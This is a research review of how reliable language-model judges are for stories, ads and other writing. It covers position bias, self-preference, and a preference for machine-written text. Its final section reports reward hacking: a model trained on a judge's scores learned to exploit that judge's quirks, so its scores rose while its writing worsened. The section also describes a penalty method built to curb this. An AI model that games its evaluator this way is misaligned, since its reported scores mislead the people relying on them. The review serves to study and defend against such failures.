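Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, ran the swap test on creative writing, using pairs from the WritingPreferenceBench collection by Ying and colleagues. The first two columns below are their figures. The last column shows the accuracy of the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. It is calculated from the first two, which is possible because a flipped pair always gives one right answer and one wrong one.

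| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | Accuracy, both orders | Accuracy where the verdict survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 51% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.0% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 53% | 55% |
| Qwen3 Max | 43.0% | 59% | 65% |
| Qwen3 32B, with reasoning | 21.3% | 64% | 68% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 59% | 61% |
| Qwen3 32B, without reasoning | 16.0% | 62% | 64% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.6% | 56% | 57% |

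The average judge changed its verdict on 37% of pairs when the order changed, compared with 31% for the ads in *LLMAdBench*. Most of the newer models did much better than GPT-4o mini, but DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.2 were still very sensitive to order. Kimi changed its verdict least often but was one of the less accurate judges. DeepSeek changed its verdict on most pairs but was right on 72% of the rest, perhaps because those were mostly the easier pairs.

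The direction of the bias also differs between models. *BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compared three judges on pairs of news summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 908 of what appear to be 1,000 pairs. It chose whichever summary came second in both orders on 794 of those pairs, and whichever came first on only one. GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on 329 pairs, also mostly in favour of the second summary. DeepSeek V4 Flash changed its verdict on 142 and showed little overall preference for either position.

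A judge's position bias on one kind of work is a poor guide to its bias on another. DeepSeek was fairly steady on summaries but not on creative writing, although the judges of summaries could call a tie and may have done so in some close cases instead of picking a winner. Claude Haiku 4.5 also varied by task, with a net bias of only 0.041 on MT-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues also show why a single order can't separate a judge's preference from its bias. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of the alternative. In their model, the log-odds that the judge prefers text A to text B are

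$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta \quad \text{(A first)}, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta \quad \text{(B first)}$$

where $\theta$ is the judge's preference for A and $\beta$ is its bias towards the first position. One order gives only the sum or the difference. With both, the average gives $2\theta$ and half the gap gives $2\beta$. Suppose a judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are 1.39 and −0.41, so $2\theta$ is 0.49 and $2\beta$ is 0.90. Without the bias, the judge would pick A 62% of the time. Given two texts it liked equally, it would pick the first 71% of the time.

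For Claude Haiku 4.5, the estimated $\beta$ was −2.35, which means that, excluding ties, it would choose the second of two equally good summaries about 99% of the time.

*MEDit-Bench* (Ogata, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows how testing a judge with the edits in only one order can make it look better than it is. Professional editors and AI models cut long videos to between one and three minutes to convey a message, such as "The revenge of the white rabbit". A Gemini model then compared the human edits with those by Gemini 3 Pro. It preferred the human edit 55.6% of the time when that edit came first and 20.2% when it came second, a difference of 35.4 percentage points.

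Human viewers preferred the professional edits 56.7% of the time. A test that used only the human-first order would have shown the judge preferring them at almost the same rate. But the judge and the viewers often disagreed about individual videos, with a kappa of 0.18 in that order. Repeating the test in the same order would not have exposed the problem either, because repeated runs agreed with each other 83% to 87% of the time.

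### Why close pairs flip most

Brocai and Becker argue that flips are less serious than they look because most of them happen on pairs of similar quality. They tested six small models on school texts that teachers had compared for ease of reading and on student essays that people had graded. On the reading texts, GPT-5.4 mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the quarter that teachers ranked furthest apart.

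Under the Bradley–Terry model, flips do less harm to a ranking when the two texts have nearly equal scores. Either text is then almost equally likely to win, so a flip barely changes the evidence about which is better. But when one text should win 95% of the time, a verdict for the other is strong evidence of a mistake.

The same bias also affects close pairs more. For the judge above, with a $2\beta$ of 0.90, a story that it would otherwise prefer 61% of the time wins 79% of comparisons when it comes first and 39% when it comes second, so the order decides the likely winner. A story that it would otherwise prefer 95% of the time wins 98% when it comes first and 89% when it comes second.

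One judge in the study, Gemma 3 4B, picked the same text in both orders for only 22% of the reading pairs and chose whichever text came first for the rest. Yet after Brocai and Becker combined both orders, its ranking correlated at 0.68 with the teachers' ranking. GPT-5.4 nano picked the same text for 78% of pairs, and its ranking correlated at 0.69.

Across the 12 combinations of judge and text set, overall consistency correlated with ranking accuracy at 0.56, which was not statistically significant. Consistency on the far-apart pairs correlated with accuracy at 0.90. Brocai and Becker conclude that the overall flip rate is a poor way to choose a judge. That goes a little far, because 12 cases are too few to rule out a useful link. In the creative-writing results above, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy across the eight judges is similar, at 0.52.

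*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a much stronger link between flips and errors. Across 13 models, those that flipped more also made more errors on chatbot answers with known labels (rank correlation 0.89). The judges ranged from small, old models to some of the best of 2025, so general ability may have driven both the flips and the errors. A high flip rate may be a good reason to reject a weak judge, but much less help in choosing between two decent ones.

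Both studies found that pairs of answers close in quality are harder to judge. Feng and colleagues gave each judge six answers to a question, either from six models of very different strength or all from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table shows how often judges gave inconsistent verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped.

| Judge | Answers from different models | Answers from one model |
|---|---|---|
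| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The human figures are not a pure measure of position bias. A different person judged each order, so they include ordinary disagreement between people.

Creative work probably produces many close pairs. In maths or coding, one answer is often wrong, while two competent stories may differ mainly in what they do well. If half of readers prefer each story, the pair is close for ranking, even if the stories are nothing alike. Leading systems can also be hard to separate, as in the advertising test by Bhat and colleagues. Separating drafts is harder still when a judge chooses the best of several or scores them during training, because they all come from one model. A judge's verdict on a single pair is most likely to depend on the order in these cases.

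### Order effects when there is only one text

Order can still affect the verdict when a model scores one text at a time, because the rubric lists the possible scores in some order. Xu and colleagues took rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5 and shuffled the descriptions so that every score appeared equally often in every position. An unbiased judge would then choose each position 20% of the time. On human-written stories from the HANNA collection, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 29% of the time and the first 14%. GPT-OSS 20B favored the first position, choosing it 26% of the time.

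The order of the criteria also affects scores. When a prompt asked for scores on all six HANNA criteria at once, moving a criterion within the list changed its average score by up to 0.77 points on the stories. On news summaries, the largest change was 0.80 points. If every text gets the same prompt, part of that shift affects them all equally and doesn't change their ranking.

But rankings also changed. Xu and colleagues took prompts with four competing chatbot answers or summaries and compared the scores judges gave under the usual order of score descriptions with their average scores over ten different orders. The top choice differed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the task. Some of these differences may come from ties, since a single order gives whole-number scores and an average can separate texts that tied.

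Telling the judge to ignore the order of the descriptions made almost no difference. On the stories, averaging over different orders raised the correlation with human scores by 0.07 to 0.08 for three of the six models and had no clear effect on the others. Three orders produced about 70% of the improvement that ten did, while asking ten times in the same order produced only 8%.

### What the remedies cost and what they leave

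The example with systems X and Y shows what each remedy for pairwise comparisons does.

| Method | Judge calls for 100 pairs | X's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| X always first | 100 | 60% |
| Random order | 100 | 44% on average |
| Both orders, averaged | 200 | 44% |
| Both orders, disagreements dropped | 200 | 40% (24 of 60) |

Randomizing the order requires no extra judgments and removes the systematic advantage. Chance still has some effect, because X may happen to come first on more of the pairs where position decides the result. In the example, X's win rate would usually fall between 38% and 50%. If each pair is judged in only one order, you also can't tell which verdicts would have flipped.

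Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the luck of which text comes first, but it doubles the number of calls. For 100 pairs, that means 200 calls. If new stories are easy to produce, a researcher could instead use those calls to judge 200 different pairs once each, in random order. The standard error of the win rate would then be about 3.5 points instead of 3.8. Running both orders makes more sense when texts are scarce or when each individual verdict matters.

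Dropping disagreements also takes 200 calls, but discards 40 of the 100 pairs. It makes Y's lead look larger, because most of the discarded pairs are likely to be close. With two systems, dropping and averaging always produce the same winner, since averaging counts each disagreement as half a win for each system. With several systems, dropping can distort the ranking if some systems lose more of their pairs than others. On the creative-writing test, dropping disagreements would have discarded 62% of DeepSeek's verdicts.

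All of these methods assume that the judge's errors come from position, but many errors have other causes. Kimi K2.6 changed its verdict when the order was swapped on only about 28 of the 263 creative-writing pairs. By the same calculation as before, on 102 other pairs it chose, in both orders, the text that people liked less. Those 102 verdicts pass the swap test, and reordering would not correct them.

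The video-editing judge had the same problem. After Ogata and colleagues averaged the two orders, it still preferred the AI edits 62.1% of the time, while viewers had chosen them only 43.3% of the time. The viewers always saw the human edit as Video A, so the order may have influenced their choices. Correcting a preference that persists across both orders requires human verdicts, whereas the swap test does not. *DIAL* (2026) therefore estimates the order effect statistically and separately uses a limited number of human comparisons to bring the result closer to what people prefer.

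## Do judges favour their own text and machine text?

After Ogata and colleagues averaged out the effect of order, their video-editing judge still preferred AI edits more often than viewers did. This preference may reflect a bias towards the kind of system that made the work. Three such biases are easy to confuse. Self-preference means that a judge rates its own output higher than the quality warrants. Family preference means that it also overrates the output of related models, as can happen when one Gemma model judges another. Machine-text preference means that a judge rates AI-written text above human-written text more than human readers do. A judge can have one of these biases without the others. For example, the Llama model that gave top marks to AI stories on Reddit prompts had written none of them.

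Most of the dispute is about self-preference, and how much of it remains once real differences in quality are removed.

### Why a raw gap in scores misleads

Suppose models X and Y each write a set of stories and then score both sets. An impartial judge would give X's stories 8 and Y's stories 6, but each model scores its own stories half a point too high.

| Judge | X's stories | Y's stories | Own score minus other score |
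|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8.5 | 6.0 | +2.5 |
| Y | 8.0 | 6.5 | −1.5 |

X and Y are equally biased, although the last column makes X look very biased and Y look modest. The bias should be measured by comparing both judges' scores for the same stories. X's stories get 8.5 from X and 8.0 from Y, and Y's stories get 6.5 from Y and 6.0 from X, so each judge favours its own work by half a point.

This works directly only if the judges are equally strict. If Y gave every story an extra point, the same comparison would show a bias of −0.5 for X and +1.5 for Y. Rankings and pairwise comparisons avoid the problem, because a judge can't place every story above the others.

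Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same distortion in real verdicts. They had four families of open models answer 194 general chat prompts and judge one another's answers in pairs. Qwen favoured its own family by a raw gap of 16 percentage points, and Yi showed no raw gap. But the raw gaps correlated at 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When the answers were held fixed, each family got more support from its own judge than from the other three, by 3.4 points for Llama, 7.6 for Qwen and Yi, and 8.4 for Gemma. No judge saw its own answers, so this is family preference, not self-preference.

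Awuni and colleagues also checked whether the favoured answers were better. On 248 comparisons where two human annotators agreed, adding the human verdict to the analysis barely changed the family effect. The annotators' overall agreement was moderate (kappa 0.48), so they may have missed small differences in quality.

### Favouritism or uncertainty?

A judge that chooses its own bad answer may be unsure which answer is good. Earlier studies took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's and counted how often the judge chose its own anyway. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues point out in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) that the judge finds these questions hard. They repeated four such studies and also tested each judge with its answer replaced by another model's answer that had also lost to the rival. They counted as self-preference only the difference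 between how often the judge chose its own answer and how often it chose the replacement.

On general chat questions, Qwen 2.5 7B gave an average of 37.6% of its vote to its own inferior answers and 32.7% to other models' inferior answers, a difference of 4.9 points. Gemma 2 9B gave them 43.5% and 20.6% respectively, a difference of nearly 23 points. Across 37,448 comparisons, uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the original methods measured, and about half of the results lost statistical significance. On news summaries, where an influential 2024 study had found self-preference, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than those of other models.

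The 89.6% figure should be applied to creative work with caution. The extra step removed about 99% of the apparent bias on one set of maths problems but 79% on the chat questions, which are closer to creative writing. Three other models decided which chat answers were inferior, so those labels may be biased themselves. If some of the replacement answers came from models in the judge's own family, the subtraction also removed preference for that family.

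In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked 12 judges yes-or-no questions whose answers a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a test. They then compared how often each judge wrongly passed its own failed outputs and those of unrelated models. On instructions like the one about commas, 11 of the 12 judges were more lenient towards their own outputs, but the effect was statistically significant for only two. On code, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-OSS 120B about six times as likely.

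A ratio of 20 could mean 20% against 1% or 2% against 0.1%. GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of code, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so the smaller figures are plausible. Its mistakes might also be unusually hard to spot. To test that explanation, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all 12 judges misjudged it. In the three hardest of four groups, GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15.

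Grouping by difficulty can't rule out a shared blind spot. A model that misreads a task will write code to fit the misreading, and may misread the task the same way when it judges the code, though other judges would easily see the mistake. Such a judge would pass the same bad code from any model, so it isn't favouring itself. Roytburg and colleagues ran a related check using only replacement answers with the same mistake as the judge's, and got results consistent with their main ones. For someone ranking models, though, the cause matters less than the effect, because a judge with a blind spot still passes its own errors.

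Pombal and colleagues also found self-preference on more subjective questions. In HealthBench, a test of medical conversations with criteria written by people, Gemma 3 4B gave itself nearly 11 points out of 100 more than its general leniency would explain, and GPT-5 gave itself more than 4. Self-preference was greater on criteria about communication than on criteria about accuracy. However, the study used a majority vote of five models in place of known right answers, and the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their model family.

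### Recent models and hidden names

The broadest result for recent models comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model wrote which. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

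A small part of the 1.22-place gap arises because the other judges push an answer down the list when they move their own up. If every judge lifts its own answer by $d$ places, the other seven answers fall by an average of $d/7$, and the measured gap is $d + d/7$. A gap of 1.22 therefore means a lift of about 1.07 places.

The differences between judges are harder to interpret. Opus 5's bias of 0.97 places was close to the maximum possible, because the other judges already ranked its answers at about 2.0 on average, which left room for a bias of only about one place. Opus 5 put its own answer above 99.4% of its rivals. Doctors hadn't finished reviewing the answers when the study came out, so nobody yet knows which judges were closer to expert opinion.

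The bias appeared even though the names were hidden. When Ansari and colleagues repeated 200 of the questions with the names showing, the bias fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so hiding names is a poor safeguard. Removing the scoring criteria did not reduce the bias either.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models as judges. Eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three showed almost no bias. The judges compared pairs of answers to 100 everyday requests, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored the answers in each pair within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The bias measure was how often a judge chose its own answer regardless of which was shown first, minus a baseline of how often it chose a given answer when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat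 chose its own answer 74% of the time against a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 19% of the time against 42%.

One of the three apparently unbiased judges, Llama 3.2 3B, chose the same answer in both orders so rarely that it had almost no chance to show a preference. The method also relies on GPT-5 and Gemini to decide which answers are equally good. If they underrate a model's answers, that model will look biased when it correctly prefers its own. Three human experts agreed with about 80% of the equal-or-unequal labels on deliberately difficult cases.

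### What causes the favouritism

One proposed cause of self-preference is that a judge recognises its own writing. The 2024 study of news summaries linked self-preference to this ability, and Pombal and colleagues found a similar link. However, Żatuchin (2026) reports in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* that two other studies tested ten models and found that they could not consistently recognise their own text. A link would not prove that recognition causes the preference, because a more distinctive style is both easier to recognise and easier to prefer for other reasons.

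Experiments with labels test more directly whether judges favour AI text because they take it to be AI text. The results suggest that they don't, since models favour text labelled as human. In a creative writing experiment described in *Everyone prefers human writers, even AI* (Princeton Center for Digital Humanities, 2025), 556 people and several models chose the text that better captured a particular style. The researchers sometimes swapped the labels, and the models' bias towards text labelled as human was 2.5 times as strong as people's. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, from UZH News, reports a University of Zurich study which likewise found that models generally trust human authors more than other AIs when told the source. A judge can therefore favour machine prose and still mark down text labelled as machine-written.

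Another proposed cause is familiarity, which researchers measure by perplexity, or how poorly a model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{-\bar{\ell}}$$

Here $\bar{\ell}$ is the average log-probability that the model gives each token (a word or part of one). In the study by Awuni and colleagues, this average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for other answers, which gives perplexities of about 2 and 4. The judge was roughly as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing between two equally likely options for its own family's answers and among four for the others.

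When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their analysis, the family effect shrank by 61% but remained statistically significant. They don't claim that familiarity causes 61% of the bias, because good writing might be both easier to predict and more deserving of support. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was less strongly linked to perplexity than to self-recognition and length. In fiction, the Llama judge of the Reddit stories gave higher originality scores to stories whose wording it could predict more easily, which fits the familiarity explanation.

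Żatuchin cites an experiment that comes closer to testing whether style causes self-preference. When both answers were rewritten in a single style, self-preference fell by a third to a half, so much of it seems to depend on how an answer is written.

Shared training could explain why text from one model is familiar to related models. Pombal and colleagues cite work in which judges favoured models trained on text that the judges had generated. Training can also give a writer and a judge the same standards. A model whose training rewarded detail will write detailed stories and score detailed stories highly, whoever wrote them. Awuni and Ansari kept the text fixed and changed the judge, but this method can't separate shared standards from favouritism. Only expert or reader judgments can show whether the shared standard is a good one.

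### Machine text against human text

The evidence that judges favour machine text is stronger, and more of it comes from persuasive writing. In *AI–AI bias* (2025), Laurito, Davis and colleagues collected human-written descriptions of 109 products, 100 research papers and 250 films. Five models wrote their own descriptions of the same items. Each model then chose which product, paper or film to recommend, given one human and one AI description of the same item. Research assistants did the same task with the descriptions by two of the models, without knowing who had written them.

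| Description | AI writer | People chose the AI version | Models chose the AI version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Paper abstracts | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Film summaries | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Film summaries | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

For abstracts and films, people mostly liked the AI versions too, so the models' preference may have been largely justified. For products, the models chose the AI version far more often than people did, which is the clearest sign of bias.

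Only 13 assistants provided the human judgements, six for each type of description, and Laurito and colleagues call the test preliminary. The assistants could also say that they had no preference, which may have lowered their figures. The study did not measure sales, so the AI descriptions could have sold more products despite the assistants' verdicts. A published letter discussed the paper's wider implications for automated decisions, and Laurito and colleagues' reply discussed the datasets, the human judges and future tests.

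The same five models wrote and judged descriptions, so Żatuchin could test whether each favoured its own. After accounting for how much the judges as a group liked each writer's text and how much each judge liked AI text in general, the extra preference for a judge's own text was 1.9 percentage points (95% range −0.8 to 4.6), so it may have been zero. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting an effect of five points but could easily have missed one of two or three. Żatuchin has a commercial interest in the answer, as the head of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, but the data are public. On this evidence, the five models, all from 2024 or earlier, shared a preference for AI text and had little or no extra preference for their own.

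Xu, Li and Jiang tested language models as judges of résumés, which are a kind of persuasive writing. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), the models preferred résumés they had written themselves to those written by people or other models, even when content quality was controlled. The abstract puts the bias against human-written résumés at 68% to 88%. That figure combines self-preference with a preference for machine text, because the favoured résumé was both the judge's own and AI-written. The models' preference for their own résumés over those of other models is better evidence of self-preference, because both were AI-written.

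In *LitReview Arena*, the judge, Qwen3 235B, ranked human writing far lower than experts did. The 105 experts ranked human-written reviews of academic research first for overall usefulness, with a rating of 1669 against 1449 for GPT-5.2, the AI system they rated highest. On the usual scale for such ratings, the human review would win about 78% of the time. Qwen3 235B ranked the human reviews eighth of ten, with a rating of 310 against 2490 for GPT-5.2, so the human review would almost never win.

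Although the judge could not rank AI systems against people, it could rank them against each other. Without the human reviews, it put the nine AI systems in almost the same order as the experts, with only two neighbouring pairs swapped. Both swaps moved a Qwen system up one place, which is what family preference would produce, but two small changes could easily be chance. Showing the judge examples of expert verdicts on similar reviews raised its overall rank correlation with the experts from 0.467 to 0.792.

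How much a judge favours machine text also depends on which readers it is compared with. In the story experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, general readers and trained writers had opposite preferences on the prompted AI excerpts.

### How far the results apply to creative work

The studies of stories, product descriptions and résumés give direct evidence that judges favour machine text in creative and persuasive work. The main evidence on whether judges favour their own text comes from studies that did not focus on such writing. Roytburg and colleagues tested maths, code, factual questions, chat, translation and news summaries. Pombal and colleagues tested instructions, code and medical conversations, and Ansari and colleagues tested medical answers. Awuni and colleagues and Yang and colleagues used general chat prompts, only some of which asked for writing.

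Judges may favour their own text more in creative work, because there is no right answer to check it against. Pombal and colleagues found more bias when judges assessed communication than when they assessed accuracy. Yang and colleagues found significant self-preference in ten of 20 models on open-ended writing tasks and in eight on requests for information, although the paper's two tables of results by task disagree. But judges showed no clear self-preference on the product, abstract and film descriptions, so a figure from medicine or code is a poor estimate of how much a judge will favour its own stories or ads.

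### Mixed panels

A panel of models from different families is the most common remedy for self-preference. Pombal and colleagues had five such judges vote on whether outputs followed instructions. The majority verdict was at least as accurate as the individual verdicts and showed less self-preference, but some bias remained.

Given the results from Awuni and colleagues, a panel with one judge from each of the four families should still have some bias. Each judge favours its own family's candidate, and its score counts for a quarter of the total. Gemma's 8.4-point advantage from its own judge would shrink to 2.1 points and Llama's 3.4 to 0.85, leaving Gemma about 1.3 points ahead of Llama in extra support. A model from a fifth family would have no favourable judge and would be about two points worse off than Gemma. Differences this small hardly matter when one model is clearly better, but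 they could decide a close contest.

When one judge on a panel came from the same model family as one of the candidates, 18.5% of individual outcomes differed from those of the balanced panel. Favouritism does not explain all of this difference, because removing one family from the balanced panel also changed 2% to 13% of outcomes. If enough models are available, a simpler rule is to leave out any judge related to either candidate.

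Using a panel of models doesn't fix the preference for machine text, because the judges share it. Each of the five models in the study by Laurito and colleagues chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones at least 77% of the time. If five judges each did so 77% of the time, independently, their majority would choose GPT-4's version 92% of the time, while people chose it only 36% of the time. In practice, judges' errors overlap, so the increase would be smaller, but voting still wouldn't bring the result closer to what people prefer.

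Asking narrower questions helps somewhat. Yang and colleagues had judges compare two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by an average of 31.5% in the most biased models. Measuring a judge's bias when it compares human and AI writing still requires human verdicts on a sample of pairs.

### An experiment that would settle it

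The experiment should have many current models write stories and ads, and then have every model judge all the texts in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. It needs several models from each family to separate self-preference from family preference. Adding models is more useful than adding comparisons. Żatuchin estimates that an experiment with eight models and 200 comparisons for each pairing of writer and judge would detect a five-point self-preference 86% of the time. With only five models, it would need about 3,000 comparisons per pairing to do as well.

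Skilled human writers should work from the same prompts as the models, and separate groups of experts and ordinary readers should judge the texts without knowing who wrote them. For ads, a live test should also record clicks or sales. If a model judge favours its own stories no more than readers do, its preference is not a bias by the readers' standard.

To test the causes, editors would rewrite some of the texts to make them more or less predictable, and experts would confirm that the quality had not changed. If familiarity is the cause, a judge should prefer the more predictable version, whoever wrote the original. If the judge still favours its own work when all versions are equally predictable and equally good, recognition becomes a more likely explanation.

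## Does a judge stay reliable when a model is trained on its scores?

A judge that overrates ornate prose will rank some finished stories too high. If the same judge supplies the reward in training, the model will learn to write more ornate prose. So a judge accurate enough to rank finished work may still be unsafe to use as a reward. Some researchers have used judges to train models whose writing people preferred, but others have ended up with models whose scores rose as their writing got worse, which is called reward hacking.

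### The training loop

Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several drafts for the same prompt.
2. The judge scores each draft.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each draft's score. The result is the draft's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that drafts with a positive advantage become more likely and drafts with a negative one less likely.

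If four drafts score 7, 5, 4 and 4, the average is 5 and the advantages are +2, 0, −1 and −1. The model then becomes more likely to write like the first draft. The calculation uses only the scores, so if the first draft got its 7 because the judge gives longer stories higher scores, the model learns to write longer stories.

### Why the top score is usually too high

Suppose a model writes 100 drafts, and the judge's score for each is its true quality plus an error. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²) = 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score is about 3.55 points above average. The share of that lead that comes from error is

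$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{error}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2}$$

which is one half here. The top-scored draft is therefore about 1.77 points better than average, and the judge overrates it by about another 1.77.

| Spread of quality | Spread of error | Lead of the top score | Part that is quality | Part that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 0.56 |
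| 0.5 | 1 | 2.80 | 0.56 | 2.24 |

The last row is probably closest to training, because all the drafts for a prompt come from one model and differ less in quality.

Picking the draft the judge scores highest still helps if done once, since that draft is better than average in every row of the table. Training on the scores is riskier because the model can learn to exploit the judge's consistent errors, though not purely random ones. For example, if the judge gives extra points to stories set in space, the model can learn to write more of them.

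Many developers add a penalty for drifting far from the starting model, as Meta did for AdLlama. If a feature adds $b$ points to the reward and the penalty has strength $\beta$, full training multiplies the odds that a story has the feature by $e^{b/\beta}$, other things being equal. Suppose 1% of a model's stories are set in space and the judge gives each of them one point too many. Training raises their share to about 3% with a $\beta$ of 1, to 60% with a $\beta$ of 0.2, and to more than 99% with a $\beta$ of 0.1. A strong penalty limits the effect of the judge's errors, but it also limits real improvement, because it applies whether or not the points are deserved.

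An accuracy test may not reveal this kind of error. If only 1% of the test pairs include a space story, a judge that gets all of them wrong loses just one percentage point of accuracy. After a model is trained on the judge's scores, nearly every story it writes could have the feature that the judge misjudges.

A judge can also choose the better answer for bad reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had models compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices, then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check the explanations against ones written by people. When the model chose the better answer, its explanation was still flawed 34% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures are only a rough guide to how often judges choose correctly for bad reasons, because a written explanation may not reflect what determined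 the verdict.

In the same study, Wang and colleagues trained a second model to score a judge's explanations while the judge was in training. A fixed scorer became less accurate as the explanations changed, but updating it throughout training kept its accuracy high.

### Improvements that people confirmed

Two studies that support using judges as rewards had people assess the results. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7B model to write Chinese greetings for occasions such as the New Year or buying a car. One reward came from a prompted judge that marked each greeting as good or bad. An automated process had refined the judge's prompt by having one model write deceptively bad greetings and another try to spot them. A second reward came from a model trained on AI agents' preferences.

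Trained evaluators, a mix of interns and full-time employees, then scored the greetings on five qualities, including creativity and emotional resonance. The table shows the share of greetings with a weighted average score of at least 2 out of 3.

| Training of the 7B model | Common greetings | Less common greetings |
|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 57.6% | 53.8% |
| Imitating examples | 90.0% | 86.2% |
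| Prompted judge as reward | 95.0% | 92.4% |
| Imitation, then reward model | 94.6% | 91.2% |

Imitation alone produced most of the improvement, though the judge-trained model still scored five or six points higher. The measure only counts greetings that pass a threshold, so it can't show whether the best greetings became more original. There was little sign of reward hacking, only a small shift in the direction it would produce. The judge went from rating the common greetings 1.6 points lower than people did, before training, to rating them 1.6 points higher afterwards.

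In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) tried the harder task of continuing a story from an outline, character profiles and the plot so far. They trained a judge on about 4,000 pairs labelled by professional screenwriters and more pairs on which several strong models agreed. The judge matched screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 62.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. They then used it to train a 72B model.

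On 300 new prompts, human annotators preferred the trained model's stories to those of the same model before this stage in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the earlier version's in 17.5%. The rest were ties. The figures against Gemini 2.5 Pro were 59.1% and 25.4%. Li and colleagues also repeated the training with a weaker reward model, which matched the screenwriters on 54.1% of pairs. Annotators preferred the stories from the model trained with the better judge, with a win rate of 62.7%. Training with a more accurate judge can therefore produce better writing, even when that judge disagrees with experts on almost a third of pairs.

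Both studies report human ratings only for finished models, so they can't show whether quality had peaked before training ended.

### When every story turned galactic

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tracked quality during training. They trained a 35B Qwen model for 200 steps, using scores from the Llama judge that Fein and colleagues had trained on Reddit votes as the reward. At each step the model wrote 16 stories for each of 32 prompts, so the judge scored about 100,000 stories in all. Baldo and colleagues tested saved versions of the model on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which has its own prompts and a 100-point scale.

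| Measure | Reward model alone | With evolving penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model score, late in training | 12.19 | 10.93 |
| EQ-Bench, best version | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| EQ-Bench, average for steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| EQ-Bench, final version | 54.8 | 60.5 |

When the reward model was the only source of reward, the reward kept rising while the EQ-Bench score fell from its peak. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. The reward model scored only the finished stories, but the share of the trained model's reasoning notes that mentioned r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

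The remedy, called Dynalize, looks for such patterns while training continues. Every five steps, a separate model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent stories along with their rewards. It looks for flaws in the stories that scored above their group's average and describes any new one as a penalty. A smaller model then checks every new story against the list, and each match costs half a point:

$$\text{reward} = \text{reward-model score} - 0.5 \times \text{number of penalties}$$

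A story with a score of 12 and three penalties gets 10.5, so it loses to a story with a score of 11 and no penalties. The system drops a penalty once no sampled story triggers it. In the creative writing run, it found 15 flaws, including needless length, escalation to cosmic stakes, sceptics who are instantly won over, and a final twist revealing a hidden hero. Some of these, such as the twist, resemble what Reddit voters had rewarded.

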